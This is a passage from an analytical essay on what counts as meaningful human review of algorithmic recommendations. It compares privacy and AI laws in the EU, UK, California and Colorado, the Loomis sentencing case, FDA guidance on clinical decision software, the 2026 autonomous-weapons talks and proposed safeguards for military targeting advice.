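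It is also unclear how far the ruling applies beyond cases with three parties. A hospital that builds and runs its own model can explain the model's output itself, so the gap that worried the judges may not arise. A patient there would probably have to argue that the doctor's approval was a formality.

### Tests of what the person does

Britain inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and rewrote it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling (the use of software to evaluate someone's personal characteristics). Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. A bank employee's involvement would presumably be meaningful if they read an applicant's statements and were free to grant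 the loan, but not if they cleared 500 refusals in a batch.

The same Act made the line less important. British organisations may now automate most significant decisions, provided they tell people, let them respond and contest the decision, and offer human intervention. A lender that can lawfully automate its refusals therefore has less reason to claim falsely that a person made them. A stricter rule still applies to decisions that use sensitive information such as health data.

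California's privacy agency finished its rules on automated decision-making technology in 2025. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. Substantial replacement means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses already using such technology for significant decisions, including hiring and lending, have until January 2027 to comply. They must then notify people and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

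An earlier draft also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human's decision. Dropping that part excluded most ranked recommendations from the rules, as long as a person properly reviews them.

The Californian test is roughly the conditional view written as a regulation. Authority to change the decision corresponds to the control condition, and knowing how to interpret the output corresponds to part of the epistemic condition. But the rules set no minimum time for the analysis. A reviewer with twenty seconds per file might have all the training and authority the rules require, and a business could still dispute whether the reviewer did any analysis in that time.

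### Laws that cover the ranking itself

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaces the state's 2024 AI law, takes a different approach. It covers technology used to "materially influence" a consequential decision about matters such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance or health care. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, and the statute lists "ranking" and "recommending" among the ways it can do so. If a letting agency's software sorts would-be tenants by predicted reliability and an employee chooses from the top ten, the law applies even if the employee chooses carefully. The law doesn't cover a tool that only summarises or organises the applications.

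According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), this threshold may be lower than the old one. But the new law requires less of the businesses it covers. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, notes that the new law drops their duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and relies on existing anti-discrimination laws. Businesses must tell people that they use the technology and, within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, explain in plain language what part it played.

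Someone who gets an unfavourable decision can also ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have training, the authority to override the decision and enough information to understand the output's main factors and limits. They must consider the available primary evidence and not "default to the system output". These are the strictest requirements for a human reviewer in any of these laws. But a business must provide the review only as far as is "commercially reasonable", and only after the harm is done. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) gives the start date as 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it.

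The EU's AI Act also starts from the software, listing uses that it treats as high-risk, including recruitment, credit scoring and assessing whether someone will reoffend. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making", as quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). To qualify, the system must do one of four limited jobs, such as performing a narrow procedural task or preparing for someone else's assessment.

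The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) read this exemption narrowly. Software that files visa documents into folders such as "travel itinerary" can qualify, but it probably can't if it also labels documents "useful" or "less useful", or ranks them in a way that evaluates them. Showing a benefits official the relevant law counts as preparatory work, whereas software that recommends what to do in the particular case plays "a decisive role". A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Under the guidelines, a developer also can't avoid the high-risk classification simply by requiring human involvement.

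The Commission therefore treats a specific recommendation as decisive regardless of how often people follow it, whereas the SCHUFA judges relied on evidence of how often people did. The Commission's approach is easier to apply before a product goes on sale, when nobody has yet followed or rejected its recommendations. But under that approach, a recommendation would count as decisive even in a court like Kentucky's, where the typical judge rejected most advice to release people without bail.

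The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. Organisations that use the systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical or behavioural features, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

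None of these duties applies yet to the listed uses. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them, partly because of delays in writing the technical standards. The amending regulation was published in July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). A timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

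The table shows how far the tests differ by applying them to Susan, the imaginary recruiter whose software ranks job applicants. It assumes that she works in each place in turn and that the AI Act's duties already apply.

| Law | Operative words | Susan reads the files and sometimes departs from the ranking | Susan approves the top names unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | "based solely on automated processing" | Probably not covered | Probably covered |
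| UK Act of 2025 | "no meaningful human involvement" | Not covered | Covered |
| California's rules | "substantially" replace | Not covered | Covered |
| Colorado's law | "materially influence" | Covered | Covered |
| EU AI Act | "materially influencing the outcome" | Covered | Covered |

The third column is less certain than it appears. If 1,000 people apply and Susan carefully reads only the top 50 files, software alone has rejected the other 950 applicants, and each of them has a good argument that the decision was solely automated.

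### A judge's discretion in Wisconsin

*State v. Loomis* (2016) raised the same problem in a criminal court. Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including fleeing from a police officer. COMPAS rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score because the company kept the scoring method secret, and that a score based on data about other people denied him an individual sentence.

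The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence because the judge had other information about Loomis, had the discretion to disagree with COMPAS, and had said that the sentence would have been the same without it. The court accepted that a sentence based on the score alone might have been unlawful. It told judges not to use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and not to treat it as "determinative" of whether a person can live safely under supervision. Judges must also give reasons that support the sentence independently of the score, and the reports they receive must include warnings about the score's weaknesses, including the secrecy of its method.

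The limits are hard to follow in practice. A judge who concludes, partly from the score, that a defendant can't safely stay in the community will normally send that person to prison. The score has then influenced the decision to imprison, even though the judge used it only for a permitted purpose.

The Wisconsin court and the European judges in the SCHUFA case applied different tests, though they used the similar terms "determinative" and "determining role". The European judges asked what banks usually did with a low score. The Wisconsin court asked what one judge had been free to do, which is close to Shany and Shereshevsky's view that the formal ability to choose is enough. SCHUFA's secrecy helped persuade the European judges that applicants needed more protection, while in Wisconsin secrecy led to a warning in the report.

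### One recommendation or a list

In American medical law, the format of a recommendation matters. Since 2016, some decision-support software for doctors has not counted as a medical device, so developers can sell it without review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To be exempt, the software must meet four criteria. It can't analyse medical images or certain signals, such as a continuous heart trace. It must work from medical information of a recognised kind, and it must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. It must also let that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't "rely primarily" on the recommendation.

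In 2022 the FDA interpreted the third criterion to mean that software offering a single, specific answer was a device, while software offering a list of options could be exempt. Frier Levitt, a law firm, reports that critics accused the agency of forcing "artificial choice" into tools even where medical guidelines pointed to one best treatment. Under that interpretation, a developer whose software found only one suitable antibiotic had a reason to display a second.

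The FDA revised its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), in January. In their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain that a list of options still meets the third criterion even if the software ranks the options by priority, but a single specific answer still fails it. However, the FDA won't enforce the rules for devices if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, observe that the agency can still change its mind, since it hasn't said that single answers are exempt.

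In the officials' examples, software that recommends one antibiotic from a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics can escape enforcement, but not if it also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection. Software may also predict a patient's risk of future heart trouble, but the FDA will regulate it if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, because a doctor in a hurry can't review the basis for the warning. Faruq and Deoras say that automation bias increases when there is too little time to consider other information.

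The rule about time has better support than the preference for lists. In the experiments described earlier, showing doctors a list didn't make them better at rejecting bad advice. The revised guidance also keeps the preference in an awkward form. If two drugs are both appropriate, software that shows only the one it ranks first is still a regulated device, while software that also shows the second can be exempt. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA doesn't say how developers should judge whether only one option is appropriate.

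If the antidepressant tool were sold in the United States, showing three drugs would help it meet the third criterion. The fourth might be harder to meet, because the tool hides each drug's name until the doctor selects it, which limits what the doctor can check beforehand.

The criterion concerns what the developer intends, although the words "rely primarily" appear to describe what doctors do. The FDA recommends that developers satisfy it by describing the software's method, data and test results in plain language. A developer could do all of this and every doctor could still click the first option without reading the description.

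### The incentive to add a signature

Suppose an employer receives 10,000 applications. Reading each one for five minutes takes about 833 hours, while spending five seconds on each to click "approve" takes about 14. If both count as human decisions, the employer saves about 819 hours by just clicking. Article 22 and the British and Californian rules all create this incentive, so each needs a way to disqualify token reviewers.

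Having a person click to approve a ranking doesn't take an employer's system outside Colorado's law or the AI Act, because the ranking itself brings the system under both. Developers have a reason to redesign or relabel the software instead, perhaps by calling a score "supplementary information" or by splitting one ranking among several modules that each look harmless. The Commission's draft addresses such splitting by treating modules that jointly influence a decision as a single system. But developers are the first to assess whether their own products are exempt, as they are under the FDA's criteria.

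A bank could evade the SCHUFA test by approving one in five low-scoring applicants at random to show that scores don't determine its decisions. Its refusal rate for that group would fall to 80%, though no one would have assessed any of the applications. The Loomis test is even easier to evade, because a judge can always say that the score didn't change the sentence. An appeal court can require other reasons for the sentence, but it can't rerun the hearing without the score to check the judge's claim.

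Inspectors can catch the most obvious failures to review a file, because computer logs show whether the reviewer opened it and for how long. A California law in force since 2025 requires a licensed professional to consider the patient's clinical history before an insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary. If an insurer's doctors signed denials as fast as ProPublica reported at Cigna, which disputes the account, the insurer would struggle to show that they had considered that history. The Uber case suggests that courts can also make a company prove that its review was real, which helps people who can't see the company's records.

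Logs are much less useful for catching a reviewer who opens every file for two minutes and then agrees with the software. Colorado forbids reviewers to default to the output, but a high acceptance rate isn't proof that a reviewer has done so. An inspector could test for this by inserting files with known errors, as armed forces could do in exercises, but none of these laws clearly requires this. Colorado leaves enforcement of its review rights to the attorney general, so a rejected applicant who suspects a sham review can't sue under that law.

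The AI Act seems the hardest to evade by having a person sign off on the AI's ranking, because the ranking determines whether the law applies and human oversight is then an extra duty. Its weakness is that Article 14 mainly regulates design. A developer can comply by giving the overseer clear information and a working override button, and the organisation can comply by appointing somebody trained to use it. If that person never presses the button, the law gives an inspector no simple way to tell whether they should have.

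## What meaningful human control requires of targeting advice

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to software that serves only military purposes, so its rules on human oversight don't protect people on a target list. Limits on targeting advice have to come from the law of war, from armed forces' own rules or from a new treaty. Diplomats have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons for more than a decade, and much of the argument has been about the phrase "meaningful human control".

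### A demand about weapons

The phrase "meaningful human control" caught on through Article 36, a British campaign group that called in 2013 for such control over individual attacks. Governments with very different aims could support this because nobody had settled what "meaningful" meant.

Heather Roff and Richard Moyes tried to define such control in a 2016 briefing paper, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*. They started from the premises that a machine shouldn't use force without any human control, and that a person who presses "fire" in response to a computer's prompt, without understanding the situation, isn't really in control. They concluded that the technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user needs accurate information about the aim, the technology and the surroundings, and enough time to judge and intervene. Somebody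 must also be accountable for the result.

The second premise applies directly to targeting advice. If the Israeli officers' account of Lavender is right, someone who approved a name after 20 seconds was acting much like the person pressing "fire" in Roff and Moyes's example. But the treaty talks were about weapons, and an autonomous weapon is usually defined as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention, which reflects only the first premise. A program that nominates targets and waits for an officer's approval falls outside this definition because it doesn't carry out the attack, even if the officer approves every target.

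### The September 2026 definition

The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member countries. Its expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems is called the GGE on LAWS. In December 2025, the group's *Rolling Text* described such a system as one that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". The group revised this wording before adopting its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

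Shortly before the adoption, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record how the group understood the definition. According to a United Nations transcript, he said it depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers built it for. He distinguished between a class of targets and a specific group of them. The definition covers a weapon that people tell to look for tanks and that works out which objects to attack, but apparently not one aimed at a particular formation that the people planning the attack have picked out. On that reading, the definition would apply roughly as follows.

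| System | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Drone that finds and attacks any tank in an area | Yes |
| Missile fired at a formation an officer picked out | Apparently not |
| Patriot battery in automatic mode | Yes |
| Patriot battery in manual mode | Arguably, since it is also capable of firing by itself |
| Software that ranks targets for an officer to approve | No, since it can't attack |

The focus on capability partly answers Blanchard and Bruun, who used the Patriot to show that a system can change category when an operator changes its mode. It does not address software that only gives advice.

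Advice might even take a weapon outside the definition. Suppose software nominates 50 vehicles, an officer approves the whole list in ten seconds, and drones attack all 50. If the officer's approval counts as picking out a specific group, the drones may not be autonomous weapons, and the software isn't a weapon. The definition would then cover no part of the operation, even though nobody had thought about any of the vehicles. In den Bosch's explanation offers some protection, because he said the personnel must "have themselves determined" the group. States could insist that approving a list unread doesn't meet this test, but he didn't say so.

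### What the experts agreed about control

The September report requires people to exercise judgement and control over the weapons it covers, and describes how they should do so. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, had urged states to keep this detail. In August, the ICRC also praised the draft's requirements for predictable weapons and for testing in realistic conditions, in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

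The ICRC wanted to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. It gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. A weapon that still classified the bus as military would hit civilians. Targeting advice can also rely on an outdated classification, as it may have done in Minab, where the database reportedly still listed a school as a military facility.

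The text weakened in the last week of talks. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session on 3 September, records In den Bosch explaining that he had removed one paragraph because some delegations rejected the word "shall" as treaty language. He said he had also changed another passage to ensure that "it can be understood", because it is difficult to ensure that people understand something.

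On the conditional view, the officer who approves an attack has to know what matters about the system. It isn't enough that they could have learned it, because a weapon with a clear manual can be understood even if nobody who uses it has read the manual.

Governments also disagree about what they accepted. Türkiye said that the references to control and judgement create no new legal standards and don't require constant direct control over a weapon. A week later, at a preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia argued that each state should choose its own methods of control. Austria complained there that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute, but it still wanted the report to become the basis for negotiating a treaty.

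### Two more years of talks

In October, seven countries proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty text in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, then suggested finishing the talks in 2028 instead (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The review conference met in Geneva in November and accepted neither plan in full.

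The countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the result to opposition from the United States and Russia. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

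Even the seven countries' plan would probably have done little about targeting advice, since Austria and others wanted negotiators to start from the September report. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons could make advice more attractive, because an army barred from letting software choose and attack targets could keep the software and have an officer approve each target. Employers have the same incentive under privacy laws that restrict only fully automated decisions.

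### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The AI company Anthropic drew the line in the same place in a 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted to use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and in February refused to drop them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models weren't reliable enough to choose and attack targets without people, but he didn't rule out such weapons permanently.

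The Pentagon said that it did not want to use AI for weapons without human involvement, and that a company shouldn't dictate its operational decisions. It then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the label in court. If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed mainly about who should set the limit. Elected governments normally decide how their armed forces fight, and an officer can't easily plan around a supplier's conditions. But the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy without the supplier's agreement, which it would need to change a contract.

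That policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This doesn't mean that a person must approve every attack. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, are exempt from this review. Such a weapon may find possible targets, track them and point them out to the operator. The directive therefore allows a machine to do most of the targeting without this review, as long as the operator makes the selection.

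In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, Villar accepts that Anthropic's refusal may have ethical value but objects that it seems to treat a human's presence as the central safeguard. She distinguishes control, which includes being able to intervene in time, from judgement, which means working out whether a particular target is lawful in the circumstances, and an officer can have control without exercising judgement.

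Villar's example is a civilian who joins in the fighting. Under the law of war, such a person loses protection only while taking part. Suppose a farmer fires at soldiers in the morning and is back in his field by the afternoon. His phone records might look much the same at both times, and a system that matches him to a pattern can't show the officer whether he is protected. Villar thinks that when software supplies a finished target profile, the officer lacks the context needed to interpret the data. She doesn't object to software that displays information and leaves people to assess it.

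The criticism is a little unfair to Anthropic, since refusing one use doesn't imply that every other use is safe. Still, Amodei listed intelligence analysis and operational planning among the military work the company's models already did. A model that is too unreliable to attack a target alone may also be too unreliable to recommend one, unless the person receiving the recommendation catches its mistakes. The Pentagon's assurance about human involvement also depends on people catching those mistakes.

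Villar goes too far, though, in treating approval of a machine's target profile as never enough. An officer who can open the intelligence behind a profile, and has an hour to read it, may understand the case well. Her distinction is also hard to apply to a system like Maven, where a yellow box around a truck is part of how the image is displayed but also directs the analyst's attention. Her argument is stronger as a case for giving officers the evidence and the time to use it.

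### Where to negotiate about advice

In their comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Blanchard and Bruun explain why rules for autonomous weapons can't simply be applied to advice. They divide targeting into four phases: setting goals, finding targets and choosing how to attack them, carrying out the mission, and assessing the results. Autonomous weapons work only in the third phase, while decision support can contribute to all four, although its use in setting goals is still mostly an aspiration.

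The legal risk also differs. A person using an autonomous weapon judges beforehand whether an attack will be lawful, and the situation may change before the weapon strikes. With decision support, the person makes that judgment with help from software that may be wrong from the start. Limits on how long a weapon operates and how far it travels reduce the first risk, but they don't protect a school that is on the target list by mistake.

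The duty to review new weapons, which gave the group Article 36 its name, clearly covers autonomous weapons. Blanchard and Bruun report that it is less clear whether the duty covers decision-support software, although the ICRC thinks it should when the software is part of a weapon platform or influences how people use weapons.

They describe three routes for governments:

1. Governments could add decision support to the existing weapons talks, which have built up a decade of expertise on how people work with targeting machines. But those talks deliberately avoid focusing on any one technology, and some people count even landmines as autonomous weapons. Problems specific to AI, such as poor training data, might get little attention. The talks would also have to choose between covering a few systems closely related to weapons and covering everything superficially.
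2. A separate process could draw on experience with AI in medicine and policing. It would cost time and money, and governments would first have to agree on its scope. A system like the Patriot might end up under two sets of rules that contradict each other.
3. Governments could take no specific approach and rely on general principles for military AI. This is flexible, but such principles are unlikely to say much about a particular danger, such as officers approving targets too quickly.

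Blanchard and Bruun, writing in 2025, think the similarities and differences could justify any of the three routes, and recommend that states consider a dedicated process. The November conference has since made the first route look worse. States that couldn't agree to negotiate binding rules on weapons are unlikely to agree on advice as well, and a new topic would give the reluctant ones more to object to.

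A separate process could avoid the consensus rule. The UN General Assembly, for example, decides by vote. But countries that voted against a rule wouldn't be bound by it, and they might include those with the most advanced targeting software. For now, governments are mostly on the third route, though not necessarily by choice.

### Precautions that the law already requires

The best argument against new rules is that the law of war already regulates the people who take the advice. Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target isn't civilian, whether a machine or a scout suggested it. Türkiye, the United States and Israel haven't joined the protocol, but the ICRC regards the duty as customary law, which binds every state.

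In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo, two specialists in the law of war, consider how software affects these duties. Blanchard and Bruun cite their work for the concern that speed, distance and bias could turn operators into passive approvers. An officer may then complete the verification step without actually checking the target.

How much checking the law requires depends on what is feasible. A crew with missiles heading towards it can't spend an hour checking, and the law doesn't require it to. But an army that chooses to attack a thousand planned targets in a day has created its own time pressure. If software has cut the work on each target from hours to minutes, the army could spend some of the time saved on checking, so it becomes harder to argue that checking isn't feasible. A commander could reply that the army needs that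 time for other targets, and the law sets no minimum time for checking.

The duty also applies before the final approval, because it covers people who plan attacks. An officer who decides that a list with 10% errors is good enough may be planning attacks in this sense, though a contractor who wrote the software probably isn't.

Russia cites existing law as a reason to reject new restrictions. This argument would be more persuasive if outsiders could see how armed forces apply that law. A general duty to verify doesn't specify how long a junior officer should take or which sources to open, and it leaves an investigator little to check afterwards.

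### What a rule about advice could specify

A more useful rule would specify what has to happen between a recommendation and an attack. It could apply only to planned attacks, leaving out emergencies such as incoming missiles.

Time is the easiest requirement to specify. Roff and Moyes wanted enough of it for human judgement, and Blanchard and Bruun call speed a key source of risk, but none of them proposes a minimum. If one person spent 20 seconds on each of a thousand targets, the job would take less than six hours. If two people each spent ten minutes on every target, it would take 333 hours of work, or about 42 people working one eight-hour shift. That is twice as many people as ran Maven in the American exercises, but far fewer than the 2,000 in the targeting cell of 2003. An army could staff these reviews and still work much faster than it used to. However, the extra people would need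 training, and some targets would move before the ten minutes were up.

Reviewers need evidence to check a target against, as well as time. Blanchard and Bruun suggest that organisations verify a system's outputs at several stages of targeting, and the Israeli army says its rules already require an independent examination of each target. To be independent, the check must use different sources from the system. If 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, a check that normally catches 80% of errors should leave 20. But if half the errors come from an outdated database and the check uses the same database, all 50 of those get through, along with 10 of the others, which leaves 60. Fresh evidence might mean another drone flight or a call to someone who knows the area. Both take resources, and drones that are checking old targets can't look for new ones.

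The philosopher Nathan Wood is sceptical of another remedy, making the software explain itself. In *Explainable AI in the Military Domain* (2024), he argues that explanations mainly help the people who design and repair a system, and matter much less to those who use it in the field. An explanation may even make users careless, because a system that explains itself seems less likely to be mistaken. Wood considers good teamwork between people and machines more important. His argument counts against the call for transparent technology in Roff and Moyes's list, but it supports training officers on how a system fails. It also fits a demand for independent evidence, since an officer can use a recent photograph of a playground without knowing how the software works.

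A broader objection is that software should not face a stricter standard than a forward observer, since armies have always fired on the observer's word without expecting the gunner to confirm it independently. One answer is that a single error in a program or its database can affect hundreds of attacks. A gunner can also ask the observer what they saw. The objection is stronger for a system with a long record of accuracy in similar conditions, and a sensible rule might allow lighter checks there.

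The person also needs the power to reject a target. Blanchard and Bruun say that reducing the risks of decision support must focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard its outputs. A reject button is easy to add, but it is harder to protect the officer who presses it, because a rejected target may later kill soldiers on the officer's own side, and everyone will know who rejected it. When an approved target turns out to be a family home, the officer can at least blame the software. A rule could forbid commanders to punish honest rejections or set quotas for approvals. Some officers would then reject good targets out of caution, and the army would have to accept that.

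Records are probably the least controversial requirement. Blanchard and Bruun describe audit trails as a commonly agreed measure in the weapons talks and consider them relevant to decision support too. A useful record would show where each target came from, what the officer opened, how long they took and what they decided, and would give a short reason for each approval or rejection. If Central Command had kept such records, it could have said whether AI helped to find its target in Iraq. Secrecy is the main obstacle. Türkiye insisted that nothing in the September report should require states to share source code or training data, and a log of real targets is at least as sensitive. Armed forces could show the logs only to military investigators, but the public would then have to trust those investigators.

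None of this shows whether officers notice mistakes. Exercises with planted false targets would, and they go further than the safeguards that SIPRI and the ICRC describe. The testing requirement that the ICRC supports applies to the weapon rather than to the officers.

The test would take a lot of work. An officer who misses one error in ten would still catch 29 in a row about 5% of the time. To be fairly confident that an officer misses fewer than one in ten, an army would therefore need to plant about 29 errors and see the officer catch them all. If one target in 20 were false, the officer would have to review 580 targets, or 97 hours of work at ten minutes each. A team of ten could finish in about ten hours, but the result would apply to the team as a whole and not to each member. Officers may also be more careful in an exercise than in a war. Planting errors in a live system would solve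 that problem, but a false target that slipped through could get people killed.

Commanders may have another reason to avoid such tests. If officers approved most of the planted schools, the army would have to slow down or change the review. A commander who carried on as before would find it hard to claim later that the review had been a serious precaution.
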